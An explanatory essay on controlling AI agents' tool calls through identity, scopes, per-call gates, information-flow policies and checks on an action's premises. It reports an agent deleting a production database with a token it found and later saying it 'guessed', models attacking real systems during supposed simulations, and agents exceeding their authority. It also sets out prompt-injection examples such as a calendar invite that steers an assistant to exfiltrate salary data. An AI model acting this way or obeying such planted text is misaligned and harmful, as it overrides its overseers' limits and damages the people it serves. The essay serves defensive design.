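# Checking the premises behind an AI agent's actions, beyond identity and permission

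## How an AI agent acts and where its actions can be checked

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop and can act through software tools as well as write text. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. A chatbot answers and waits for the next message, whereas an agent built on the same model can go through a company's files, send an email, edit code or switch off a server, then use the result to decide what to do next. *SkVM* (2026), a preprint on reusable skills for agents, describes the basic loop, in which the agent receives a task, reasons about what to do, asks for a tool, observes the result and reasons again until it completes the task. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),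 instead defines agents by their ability to make decisions and take actions toward complex goals with limited human supervision.

A tool call is a request from an agent to a tool. It names the tool and supplies the details, for example "stop server" and the server's identifier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a preprint survey by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), defines tool calls broadly, as any request through which the model causes an outside system to read, write, compute or send something. Looking up a calendar therefore counts just as a payment does. Including lookups matters because what an agent reads early on affects what it does later. The survey cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that change things rather than only fetch information.

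The model acts on these systems indirectly, by producing text that includes structured requests. A second program, the harness, picks up each request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, summarize the arrangement: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." Claude Code and OpenClaw are widely used harnesses. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four parts: the loop, an interface to tools, management of the information given to the model, and controls such as limits and verification. This definition excludes programs without controls, so it is stricter than the description in *SkVM*, where the harness mostly connects things.

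An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In a company, this could be the employee who typed the request or the firm that set the agent up, and the two can disagree. The employee may ask for something that the firm's policy forbids, or the firm may have connected tools that this employee has no right to use. Surapani and colleagues apply the word "principal" to five layers, from the human user down to the tool itself, because any link in a long chain of agents and sub-agents can lose or widen the authority that the human granted.

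### From request to effect

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud costs, the rent it pays for servers in another company's data centre. The company is the principal. The harness logs in to the cloud provider with a credential, a piece of signed data that identifies the agent and its principal. The credential's scope, the set of actions it permits, includes listing servers, reading their usage figures and shutting them down. The agent could save little money without that last permission.

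The agent calls one tool to list the servers and another to fetch the usage figures. One server shows almost no activity for the past two weeks. The model writes a short plan that says the server is unused and should be stopped to save the monthly fee. It then proposes a tool call to stop the server, and the harness passes the call to the provider. The provider's software confirms that the credential is genuine and that its scope covers the action, then switches the server off. The agent reports the saving and moves on to the next server.

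But a payment system depends on that server and contacts it only at the end of the month. The figures correctly showed two quiet weeks, but the conclusion drawn from them was false. Payments fail a few days later.

This invented case is deliberately ordinary. The agent did what the company asked, using powers the company had given it on purpose, and nobody broke in or stole a password.

### Login, gate, effect, log

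The first possible check on this path is at login, when the provider's software establishes who is connecting. Security engineers call this authentication, and it often relies on a digital signature.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically related numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. To sign data, software condenses it into a short digest and uses the private key to compute a signature from that digest. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the data, and the check fails if the data has changed since signing. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a valid signature is therefore evidence of who signed the data and that nobody has altered it since. Both depend on the private key staying secret, because anyone who steals a copy can sign as the owner.

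A valid signature does not show that the signed data is true. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the web consortium W3C's standard for signed credentials, states explicitly that verifying a credential does not involve judging the truth of its claims. Verification tests whether the credential is an authentic and current statement from its issuer. So if the company's inventory program signs a record that lists the server as unused, the signature remains valid even while the payments fail. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues explain that a signature can prove that the holder of a key delegated some authority, but not that a human understood and intended the particular action an agent later derived from that authority.

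The action can next be checked when the model proposes a tool call, which the harness can still refuse to run. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the harness may then check permissions, apply policy rules, validate the details of the call, or ask a human. The gate is the component outside the model that allows the action, blocks it, or escalates it to a person.

Surapani and colleagues accept that training a model to refuse bad actions reduces the number of bad proposals, but they argue that training cannot be the only barrier. A trained model follows its training most of the time but not always, nobody can prove in advance how it will respond to every hostile input, and its refusal leaves no record of a policy decision. They also point to reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the goal its designers measured while defeating the one they meant. That risk is a reason to keep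 the control over a model's actions outside the model.

In the server case, the model has already concluded that the server is unused, so asking it again with the same figures will probably produce the same answer. A gate outside the model helps here only if it uses information the model lacked, such as a list of which systems depend on which servers.

That list might fail to load. A gate that fails closed blocks the action whenever it cannot complete its check, while one that fails open allows it. If the gate fails closed and blocks the shutdown, the company pays a little more rent. Failing closed would do more harm if the agent were trying to restart a crashed payment server and the gate's database had crashed too. Failing closed also helps only when the gate cannot complete its check. If the list loads but somebody forgot to add the payment system to it, the gate allows the shutdown.

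The cloud provider's software carries out the action, so it is the last place where the action can be stopped. Surapani and colleagues count at least six places for a gate between the model and the resource. A gate close to the model has plenty of information about the task, but a call can bypass it by taking another route. A gate close to the resource can stop the call whichever route it takes, but has much less information. In the server case, the harness has the request to cut costs and the figures that the model read. The provider has neither, though in the second before the shutdown it could check whether another machine has a connection open. For this server, that check would find a connection only at the end of the month. Surapani and colleagues propose putting gates at several of these places at once.

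After an action takes effect, only the log is left to check. According to Surapani and colleagues, a useful log records the task, the authority behind the call, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the gate's decision, all in a form that the agent cannot erase. A log cannot recover the failed payments, but it can show an engineer which server to switch back on, and the company can use it as evidence if it disputes what the agent did. Many organisations seem to lack such records. In a 2026 industry survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which the same preprint cites, only 28% could trace agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems.

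### When the text an agent reads is hostile

An agent reads material that outsiders wrote, and an attacker can exploit this through prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model follows them as if they had come from its user. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, the attack works because developers join their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, and current language models enforce no security boundary between the two.

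Surapani and colleagues trace a constructed example in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant reads the invitation and proposes to fetch the salary from the personnel system, which the gate blocks. It then proposes an email to the outside address, which the gate also blocks. The gate doesn't need to recognise the instruction as an attack, because the user had delegated only the reading of a calendar and the invitation was labelled as untrusted. A gate at the email service alone would have only a valid credential and an outside recipient to go on, so it would have to block all outside mail or let this message through.

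This defence helps much less in the server case, because the company has delegated the task of shutting down servers to the agent. Suppose an attacker or a careless colleague has typed "retired, safe to stop" into the server's description. The note contains no command for a filter to catch. It is in the company's own records, which a gate would normally treat as trusted, and it leads the agent to an action within its scope.

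### Who is asking, whether they may, and whether it is true

The shutdown raises three separate questions that are easily confused: who is asking, whether they are allowed to do it, and whether their beliefs about the situation are true. The credential establishes who is asking, and the scope establishes whether they are allowed. No step in the path described establishes whether the server is unused, although the shutdown depends on it. A proposition that an action depends on in this way is a premise of the action.

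A fairly similar accident happened in April 2026. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the cloud host Railway's account of it. A customer's agent found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume behind a production database. The token was genuine, so Railway's software carried out the request as it would for any deployment script. The agent had treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes the agent's later explanation that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, the test copy of the system. Such an explanation is weak evidence of what drove the agent, but a false belief about what the command would affect would explain much of what it did.

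The parallel is imperfect because the token gave access to the customer's entire account, the broadest access Railway offers, and Abdelwahab concedes that the work required less. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent believed. Railway recovered the data and has since changed its API so that customers can undo a deletion within 48 hours. This change limits the damage from a false belief but does not check whether the belief is true.

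The cost-cutting agent is harder to fix by narrowing its access, because it must be able to shut down servers. To give it a credential that excludes exactly the servers still in use, someone would already have to know which servers those are.

NIST's consultation mostly covers identity and permission. Booth and colleagues asked industry about identifying agents, authenticating and authorising them, logging what they do and defending them against prompt injection. They also asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how a log could protect that intent from tampering. They did not ask how anyone would find out whether the server was really unused.

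## What credentials and permission scopes establish

An agent's identity is the set of facts that lets a service tell the agent apart from other programs and from people. Surapani and colleagues propose that the identity record should list the running copy of the agent, the company that operates it, the person or process that authorised it, the tools it can use and the period of validity. Delegation passes authority from a principal to an agent, and scope is the extent of that authority.

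A company can get one of these right and another wrong. An employee who gives an agent her password has delegated her authority, but the agent has no identity of its own, so the logs record its actions under her name. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes such sharing as common and recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to those of its user. Another company might register the agent properly and intend to delegate one small task, but issue a credential for the whole account because that is quicker to set up.

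Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, point out that authority over a broad class of operations does not determine whether a particular request is allowed. An agent may have authority to stop servers, but whether it may stop a particular one depends on the server's account, the current policy and the time. They treat evidence of identity, delegation, authorisation and execution as separate. A valid credential, for example, does not show which command ran.

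### Issuing, narrowing and revoking a token

OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where people let one app read their calendar in another, provides many of the mechanisms for delegation. It uses tokens, which are short pieces of data that software attaches to its requests as credentials. For the cost-cutting agent, the process could work as follows.

First, the agent's program must identify itself. Cloud systems can do this with SPIFFE, a standard that gives each running program an identity document. Surapani and colleagues keep this credential separate from any permission to act, because a single credential for both could give access to everything the agent might ever need.

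The company's authorisation server then compares the employee's request with company policy. If policy permits the request, the server issues and signs a token that lists the agent, the employee, the permitted actions, the service that may accept it and the token's expiry time. The signature proves that the server issued these exact terms.

Suppose the agent delegates reading usage figures to a sub-agent. The sub-agent doesn't need to stop anything, so the harness exchanges the first token for a narrower one. According to Silverlock in *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, Token Exchange, an existing OAuth extension, can limit the new token to particular services, resources or actions. One field names the program now acting, and nested fields can record the programs that acted before it. The authorisation server signs the new token, certifying its terms and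 the chain of names.

Permissions narrow properly when the agent may make only calls that the employee may make, and the sub-agent only calls that the agent may make. Token Exchange allows this narrowing but does not require it, because the server's policy determines what the new token contains. Surapani and colleagues also describe macaroons, tokens to which a holder can add restrictions, such as a time limit or a maximum number of uses, before passing them on. A restriction takes effect only if the service that receives the token can interpret it.

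The harness sends the token with each request to the cloud provider, which checks the token's signature, expiry time and scope. Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary bearer token can use it in the same way. A standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) prevents this by tying the token to a private key in the harness, which uses the key to sign a proof for every request. The signature proves that the sender holds the key, so someone who has stolen only the token can't use it.

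But as Silverlock notes, the proof covers a request's method and web address but not its body, query parameters or tool call arguments. If the server's identifier is in the body, the proof is equally valid for a request to stop a different server. Silverlock proposes that the harness freeze the complete request before the authorisation check and then send exactly that version.

The simplest way to end the agent's authority is to let the token expire after a few minutes. Revoking it earlier takes more work, because every service that might accept it has to be notified. Surapani and colleagues list many reasons to revoke, including that the task has ended, someone has removed a tool or changed the model, or a monitor has detected an injection. They would mark the agent as suspended or retired and keep its record, so that the company can later establish who did what. When a task crosses several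 companies, how quickly each partner learns of a revocation remains an open problem, and a sub-agent may keep working for a while after its parent has lost all authority.

### A decision on every call

A token with the right scope can still cover thousands of possible calls. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, a preprint, proposes a separate decision on each of them, which he calls pre-action authorisation. He writes it as a function:

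authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, with its name, parameters and context. P is the agent's passport, a signed credential that lists the agent's capabilities and limits, such as a maximum payment. Π is a policy pack, a set of written rules for one type of action. The function returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and a signed log entry L.

The software checks each call in a fixed order. It first denies the call if the passport is inactive or lacks the required capability, if no policy exists for that type of action, or if nobody has verified the party behind the agent as thoroughly as the policy requires. It then tests the call against each rule, such as "amount above the passport's limit", and denies it at the first match. A call that passes all these checks goes ahead unless the passport requires human approval, in which case the software escalates it.

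Uchibeke asks for five properties. The same inputs must always give the same decision (determinism), and every valid set of inputs must get one (completeness). The software must fail closed when the passport is invalid or the policy is unavailable. No call may run without an "allow" decision (non-bypassability), and every decision must leave a signed record (auditability). Four of these follow from the algorithm. Non-bypassability also requires the harness to invoke the check before every call, which Uchibeke assumes but does not prove.

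His company, APort, tested its implementation in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, they succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts. Most of the other attempts failed because the model declined to propose the transfer, and the gate stopped only five. Under a restrictive policy, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

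That second result is less impressive than it looks, because the restrictive policy granted no capabilities and set a spending limit of $0, so a breach would have required a fault in the software. The contest shows that persuading the model doesn't change the gate's decisions, but it gives little idea of how well the gate works when the policy lets the agent do enough to be useful. Uchibeke also has not yet implemented escalation in the reference software, so for now the gate itself can only allow or deny.

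### Finer permissions

Uchibeke's first version judges each call on its own, and he concedes that an agent could break one forbidden payment into several permitted ones. Silverlock's model for Cloudflare also considers the task's history, with the rule to "authorize every action against the task and its accumulated state". At the start, software computes a ceiling on the agent's permissions. It includes a permission only if an approved template for this kind of task lists it, the principal and the agent service both hold it, and the data owners allow it. During the task, the set of permissions can shrink but never grow, through a mechanism Cloudflare calls the Trust Ratchet.

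Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. Once the agent has fetched the report, the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has closed the routes to the processor and to vendor support. Later the agent reads a ledger entry containing an attacker's instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The task originally allowed support cases, but the ratchet has removed that permission, so the harness blocks the call and the network separately blocks a direct connection.

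Silverlock gives no measurements for the example, and he admits a large gap when one agent serves several people. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not, the agent can leak them to Bob through a summary it wrote for Alice. He knows of no widely deployed system that prevents this end to end.

Somebody has to write Cloudflare's templates in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write a policy for each task. Each policy is a set of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "allow a Slack message when the recipient is Alice". The gate blocks any call that matches no rule. As the agent learns more, the language model proposes changes to the policy.

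An attacker could exploit those changes, so a second program checks them. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the old one forbade. Any other update needs approval. The check uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, so a fooled language model cannot widen its own permissions without approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

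On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and an approver that accepted every widening of permissions, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore came from the quality of the policies the model wrote, not from the guarantee against unapproved widening. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes hand-written policies as error-prone and notes that Progent's guarantees depend on the policies being correct and complete. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need no extra permission, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring one of several acceptable products.

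An attacker may also corrupt the data that goes into a tool without changing which tool is used, for instance by changing the recipient of an email the user asked for. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 with such attacks in mind. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts values from untrusted material and cannot send instructions back to the first. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its values and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

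*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which systems an agent can reach. A sandbox that permits outgoing mail will let through a plausible email containing stolen data, but CaMeL can block it because of where the data came from. The paper also warns that Python's flexibility makes it hard to analyse a plan before it runs and to give strong guarantees about where information can flow.

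For purchases, Mastercard and Google put the user's limits into a signed document. Mastercard presents Verifiable Intent as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised, for use by shoppers, merchants and card issuers. According to a summary by the Legal Context Protocol, the issuer signs a first layer that links the customer to a means of payment and lasts about a year. The user signs a second layer that sets the agent's limits. The newsletter writer Linas lists these limits as approved merchants, product categories, budget periods and caps on the amount.

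A shopper might sign an authorization to buy running shoes from either of two shops, for up to $150, before the end of the month. Google's related payments protocol, AP2, also uses the merchant's signature. Under its *Checkout Mandate*, the record includes a digest of the checkout document that the merchant signed, so nobody can swap the basket unnoticed. Together, the signatures can show that the customer set these limits and that the merchant offered this basket, but not whether the shoes fit.

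### Where the standards stand in late 2026

Most of the parts for identifying agents and delegating to them exist, but the standards bodies are still working out how to combine them. NIST's August post lists SPIFFE, OAuth and DPoP as foundations that companies can use today. It also cites Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can carry the details of a transaction, whereas an ordinary scope might only read "send email". Transaction Tokens, another specification, would carry the context of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents.

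NIST's project on agents is at an early stage. Its applied cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still inviting comments on what the project should cover, on a page titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence and replaces "AI"). The concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. They cover how agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). A post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

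*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents without inventing new protocols. Its writers include people from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted their draft and replaced it with one of its own. The work therefore has more backing than an individual's proposal, but it is still a draft, and the July version aimed only at informational status.

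The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, has a specification called AuthZEN that gives services a common way to ask an outside gate for a decision. In its comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the identity layer that agents depend on as "still maturing" and warned that users expect more of it than companies have built.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at ways to issue credentials to agents and tie them to their users. NIST describes this work as "in early phases". The alliance is also working on payments, and Kaushik, its chief technology officer, reports that Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to it for standardisation. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* specification is at version 0.1.

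### The case for stopping here

Because so much of this is unfinished, a company could reasonably put all its effort into permissions before checking whether its agents' beliefs are true. A rule that no payment may exceed $100 applies equally whether the agent is right, mistaken or under an attacker's control. Enforcing it doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's reasoning or trust its account of itself. The rule also caps losses from causes its author didn't anticipate.

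Checking permissions is also fast. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision on the provider's side, excluding the network trip, while tool calls typically take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds. Checking a belief takes longer because it requires fresh information, which can itself be late or wrong. Silverlock prefers to shrink what the agent can do, "so there is less to judge in the first place". A narrower token would have prevented the Railway deletion, which supports his view.

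This is a strong argument for fixing permissions first, but a weaker one for stopping there, because a rule can limit only what it counts. A limit of three shutdowns a day holds whatever the agent believes, but the agent may still shut down the server that the payment system depends on. A deterministic rule can also be badly chosen, and then it produces the same bad result every time.

### The unused server under each check

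The cost-cutting agent has read usage figures from two quiet weeks and proposes to stop a server that the payment system contacts at the end of each month. The table covers the case where the company set up each check competently, using what it knew beforehand.

| Check | What it would stop | Result for the mistaken shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed token with DPoP | A stranger, or a thief who has the token but not the harness's key | Allows it: the agent is genuine and the scope includes stopping servers |
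| Uchibeke's pre-action authorisation | Deleting a server, or stopping one in an account outside the passport's limits | Allows it: the call breaks no written rule |
| Cloudflare's Agent Access Model | Shutdowns after the task has ended, or sending the usage figures outside the company | Allows it: stopping servers is the task, and reading usage figures gives no reason to remove that permission |
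| Progent | Stopping a server that the current policy does not cover | Allows it, or sends it for approval if the first policy covered only reading |
| CaMeL | A shutdown that rests on data from a source the policy distrusts | Allows it: the figures came from the provider's own monitoring |
| Verifiable Intent | A purchase above the limit, from another merchant or outside the budget period | Does not apply; a similar signed mandate for shutdowns would show that the company had authorised this one |

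Uchibeke lists actions within scope that have unintended side effects among the things his design does not defend against. The company could add a rule that a server must have been idle for 45 days, long enough to catch a monthly connection. But his rules compare values in the call with those in the passport and are not allowed to consult outside systems, so something else has to supply the number of idle days. If the agent supplies it, the gate is only comparing the agent's own belief with a threshold. If separate monitoring software supplies it, the rule would catch the error, and the gate would be checking a fact about the server as well as a permission.

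Under Progent, a lot depends on the first policy. If asked to cut costs, the language model may well write a rule that allows stopping any server. A stricter first policy would allow only reading, so permission to stop this server would widen the policy and require approval. A human approver could ask colleagues about the server first, but will probably approve if she has only the figures showing little activity. A system set to approve automatically will approve the change.

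CaMeL could do better if the mistake came from the "retired, safe to stop" note in the server's description. The interpreter could tag that text as editable by any employee, and a policy could refuse shutdowns based on it, provided the tags follow the reason for choosing this server as well as its identifier. The tags would give a policy no similar grounds to refuse a shutdown based on the usage figures, because those were accurate and came from a trustworthy source.

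A narrower scope might have prevented the outage, depending on which servers it excluded. If it excluded every server labelled "production", and somebody had given this server that label, the provider would have refused the call. But when people assign labels, they can easily overlook a machine that one system contacts once a month. A scope restricted to test servers would also have prevented the outage, though it would have eliminated most of the savings. The company could even limit the agent to recommending which servers to stop, but an employee would then be deciding from the same two weeks of figures.

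Limiting the type of action is more dependable because it doesn't require knowing which servers are in use. If the scope allows an agent to stop a server but not delete it, the server's disk and data will usually remain intact. The company can then restart the server, although the payments will already be late.

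## What a premise of an action is, and why permission does not cover it

The shutdown went wrong because the agent believed that nothing needed the server. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026), a preprint on agents that read screens and documents, offers a test for identifying such beliefs. A proposition about the world is a premise of a proposed action if changing whether it is true would change the correct decision about the action, say from "allow" to "ask" or "block", while the user's instruction and the policy on tools stay the same.

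Shutting down a server depends on the premise "nothing needs this server", because if that were false, the correct decision would be to block the shutdown rather than allow it. Whether the server is in Dublin doesn't affect the decision, so an agent that has the city wrong has made a harmless factual error. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between an invented object in a picture caption and an invented recipient in a payment instruction.

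The test is useful only if the "correct" decision is the one the company would make if it knew the facts. The company's written rules allow the agent to stop any server, whether or not anything needs it. If the correct decision were whatever those rules produce, the fact that this server is unused would not count as a premise, and permission would cover everything by definition. Defining the correct decision by what the company would decide leaves some room for judgement, because two managers who disagree about how bad an outage would be may also disagree about what the action depends on.

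A premise differs from an intention, such as the agent's intention to cut costs, which can be good or bad but not true or false. It also differs from permission, because the company creates permission by granting it, but nobody can make a server unused by signing a document.

Reasons are easier to confuse with premises. "It costs $300 a month" is a reason to stop the server, but the decision would be the same at $280, so the exact fee is not a premise. An important premise may also be missing from the agent's reasons. In the server case, the plan mentioned the quiet fortnight and the monthly fee but not the possibility that some system connects only at the end of the month. The test also concerns what would make the action right, which may differ from what led the agent to act.

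The idea comes from classical planning, a branch of AI decades older than language models. STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, described each action by its preconditions, which are the facts that had to be true beforehand, and by the facts it would make true or false. For example, a robot could push a box into the next room only if it was beside the box and the door was open. The planner looked for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions would hold when its turn came.

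Those preconditions determined whether an action would work. But an agent can successfully stop a server that a payment system depends on, so its premises must also include the conditions that make an action right. Zhang and colleagues write some of these conditions down in advance. Before a click, for example, their software must confirm that the button exists where the agent says it is, that it fits the task and that it comes from a safe source. Nobody can write down everything that would have to be true for an action to go well, though. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called this the qualification problem.

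### What agents get wrong

Many premises concern the current state of a system, such as whether anything depends on a server or what a file contains. Agents sometimes act on these premises without checking them. *ACCORD* (2026), a preprint on agents that act without enough information, describes agents that find the right note or record but write code for the format they assume it has, when they could have read it with one tool call.

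Other premises concern the source of information. If the server's description reads "retired, safe to stop", the justification for shutting it down depends on whether the person who wrote that knew. *AIRGuard* (2026) calls it "authority confusion" when an agent treats content that an attacker could have influenced as sufficient justification for an action. An email address can be correctly spelled and appear in a document without belonging to anyone the user wants to write to.

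An action may also depend on the agent's authority to act on a particular target. This authority differs from permission when a platform allows more than people have assigned. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents that share infrastructure, such as several coding agents on one build system. Each has its own assignment, but the platform does not stop any of them from acting on another's work. Forged approvals also exploit this kind of premise. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) includes them among the situations that lead agents to exceed their authority. A fake policy changes what the agent treats as allowed, while its credential stays the same.

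Agents can also be wrong about their own situation, such as which account they are using, whether they can undo a step, or whether they are working in a test or on a live network. In 2026 several Anthropic models attacked real systems during security tests that their instructions described as simulations.

Finally, an action can depend on what the user wants. "Clean up the old servers" doesn't specify which servers count as old. Users can also ask for the wrong thing. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, builds on the XY problem, familiar from technical support, in which a person asks about an attempted solution X when the real problem is Y. Its example is a driver who asks how to install a louder stereo because the engine is rattling. Premises about what the user wants are hard to check from outside because only the user can settle them, and the user may not have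 thought about them yet.

### Settled, refuted or open

Whether a premise is true and whether the agent had good grounds for it are separate questions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, make the second one precise. Let φ be the set of situations in which the premise holds, and let σ be the set of situations that fit everything the agent has observed. Then:

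- if σ ⊆ φ, the premise holds in every situation that fits the evidence, so the evidence settles it;
- if σ ∩ φ = ∅, it holds in none of them, so the evidence refutes it;
- otherwise the premise is open.

A server that nothing has contacted for two weeks may be abandoned, or it may be one that a single system contacts at the end of each month. The agent therefore acted on the premise that nothing needed this server before that premise had been confirmed.

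Zhao and colleagues' standard allows an agent to act only if each premise meets one of three conditions: the evidence has settled it, the user has answered a question about it, or the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. They take the standard from linguistic work on presupposition. For example, someone who asks to cancel "the reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that exactly one such reservation exists.

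They also prove that if two situations look identical through every tool the agent may use, the agent is equally likely to act in both before it asks its first question, whichever model it runs on. Adding a check doesn't help if the check uses only the same material. So the cost-cutting agent could not have found its mistake by thinking longer about the same two weeks of figures.

The distinction helps with a premise that is true by luck. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a case in which three developers had turned off the step where they approved each command. Two of their agents then issued commands to delete tables in production databases. Both targets were scratch tables that a developer had recently created and meant to rebuild, so nobody lost any data. If the agents had merely assumed that these were scratch tables, the deletions would still have passed the counterfactual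 test but failed Zhao and colleagues' standard. A gate should apply the stricter standard, because it has to decide before anyone knows whether the guess was right. Zhang and colleagues similarly count a precondition as unsupported if it comes only from untrusted content, even if it is true.

A premise can also become false before the action takes effect. "The server is idle" may be true at 9:00, when the agent reads the figures, and false at 9:05, when the shutdown takes effect. A premise should therefore specify the time at which it must hold, which may be later than the action. In the server case, the company needed to know whether anything would use the server in the weeks ahead.

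A true premise can also support the wrong action. The server had been almost idle for two weeks, and the agent had read this correctly. The premise passes the counterfactual test, since stopping a busy server would be wrong. But the test identifies premises that an action needs, and the truth of one doesn't establish the others. A gate that verified only this premise would approve the shutdown, and the company would probably feel safer than it did without the gate.

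### Dividing trust by risk

One remedy for permissions that ignore what an agent believes is to make belief part of the permission decision. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) propose this in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of research on agent security. Their Belief-Intention-Permission framework divides an agent's work into three stages. Belief is the agent's picture of the world, formed from instructions, documents and tool results. Intention is the plan it derives from that picture, and permission is what the system lets it carry out. The result of each action feeds into the next belief, so an early mistake can carry over into later plans and actions.

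The framework allows or refuses an action according to a "safety margin ratio":

SMR = (T_B × T_I) / R_P

T_B is trust in the agent's beliefs, the product of scores for the reliability of the data's source, the model's confidence, and whether the model reaches the same belief when it reasons again. T_I is trust in the plan, the product of a score for the tool's origin and one for the safety of the data the tool will return. R_P is the risk, the highest of three scores for how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, and how far the damage could spread. The system allows the action if the ratio is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the ratio is below a lower one, and asks a person if the ratio is in between. Shi, Du and colleagues call the general approach belief-aware access control, because an agent's permissions would shrink as its sources became less reliable or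 its confidence fell.

Two worked examples compare a ratio of scores with a threshold. In the first, an AI phone called Doubao reportedly caused apps to freeze its users' accounts in December 2025 because its agent tapped the screen at superhuman speed to grab tickets. The scores are 1.0 for belief, 0.9 for the tool, 0.2 for the robotic plan and 0.9 for risk, which gives (1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.2, below the threshold of 1.2. In the second, hidden text in an advertisement tells an agent to transfer money. The ratio is (0.09 × 0.3) / 1.0 = 0.027, below the threshold of 1.5.

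These examples don't show that belief made any difference, because both actions would have missed their thresholds even if the system had trusted the agent completely. All the trust scores lie between 0 and 1, so their product cannot exceed 1. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1.11 when the risk is 0.9, or 1 when the risk is 1.0. Shi, Du and colleagues also chose the scores by hand and don't derive the thresholds. They use the 0.2 for tapping speed in place of a score that they had defined as the safety of returned data.

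Parts of the ratio are measurable. The harness can record where a document came from, and an engineer can estimate how hard a deletion is to reverse. Confidence is much harder to measure, because the probabilities a model assigns to its words are an imperfect guide to whether it is right. Shi, Du and colleagues admit that the field still needs measures that an attacker can't fake. They also list proving which inputs a model's output relied on as an unsolved problem. Without that proof, nobody can be sure which inputs' reliability to put into the belief score.

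Even with perfect measurements, the ratio could miss the mistaken shutdown. The figures came from the provider's own monitoring and the model's confidence was presumably high, so suppose total trust is 0.9. If someone rates the risk at 0.4 because a stopped server is easy to restart, the ratio is 2.25 and the shutdown goes ahead. A rating of 0.9, given because payments depend on the server, lowers the ratio to 1.0, which is below both thresholds. The result depends on whether the person scoring the risk knows the fact that the agent got wrong. Shi, Du and colleagues present the framework as a way to organise research, not as a rigid guide, and it works well enough for that.

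### The argument from permitted mistakes

The case for checking premises directly runs as follows:

1. Some harmful actions fall within an agent's scope.
2. In many of these, a false premise is what makes the action harmful.
3. Someone or something other than the agent can check that premise.
4. So permission checks should be supplemented with checks on premises.

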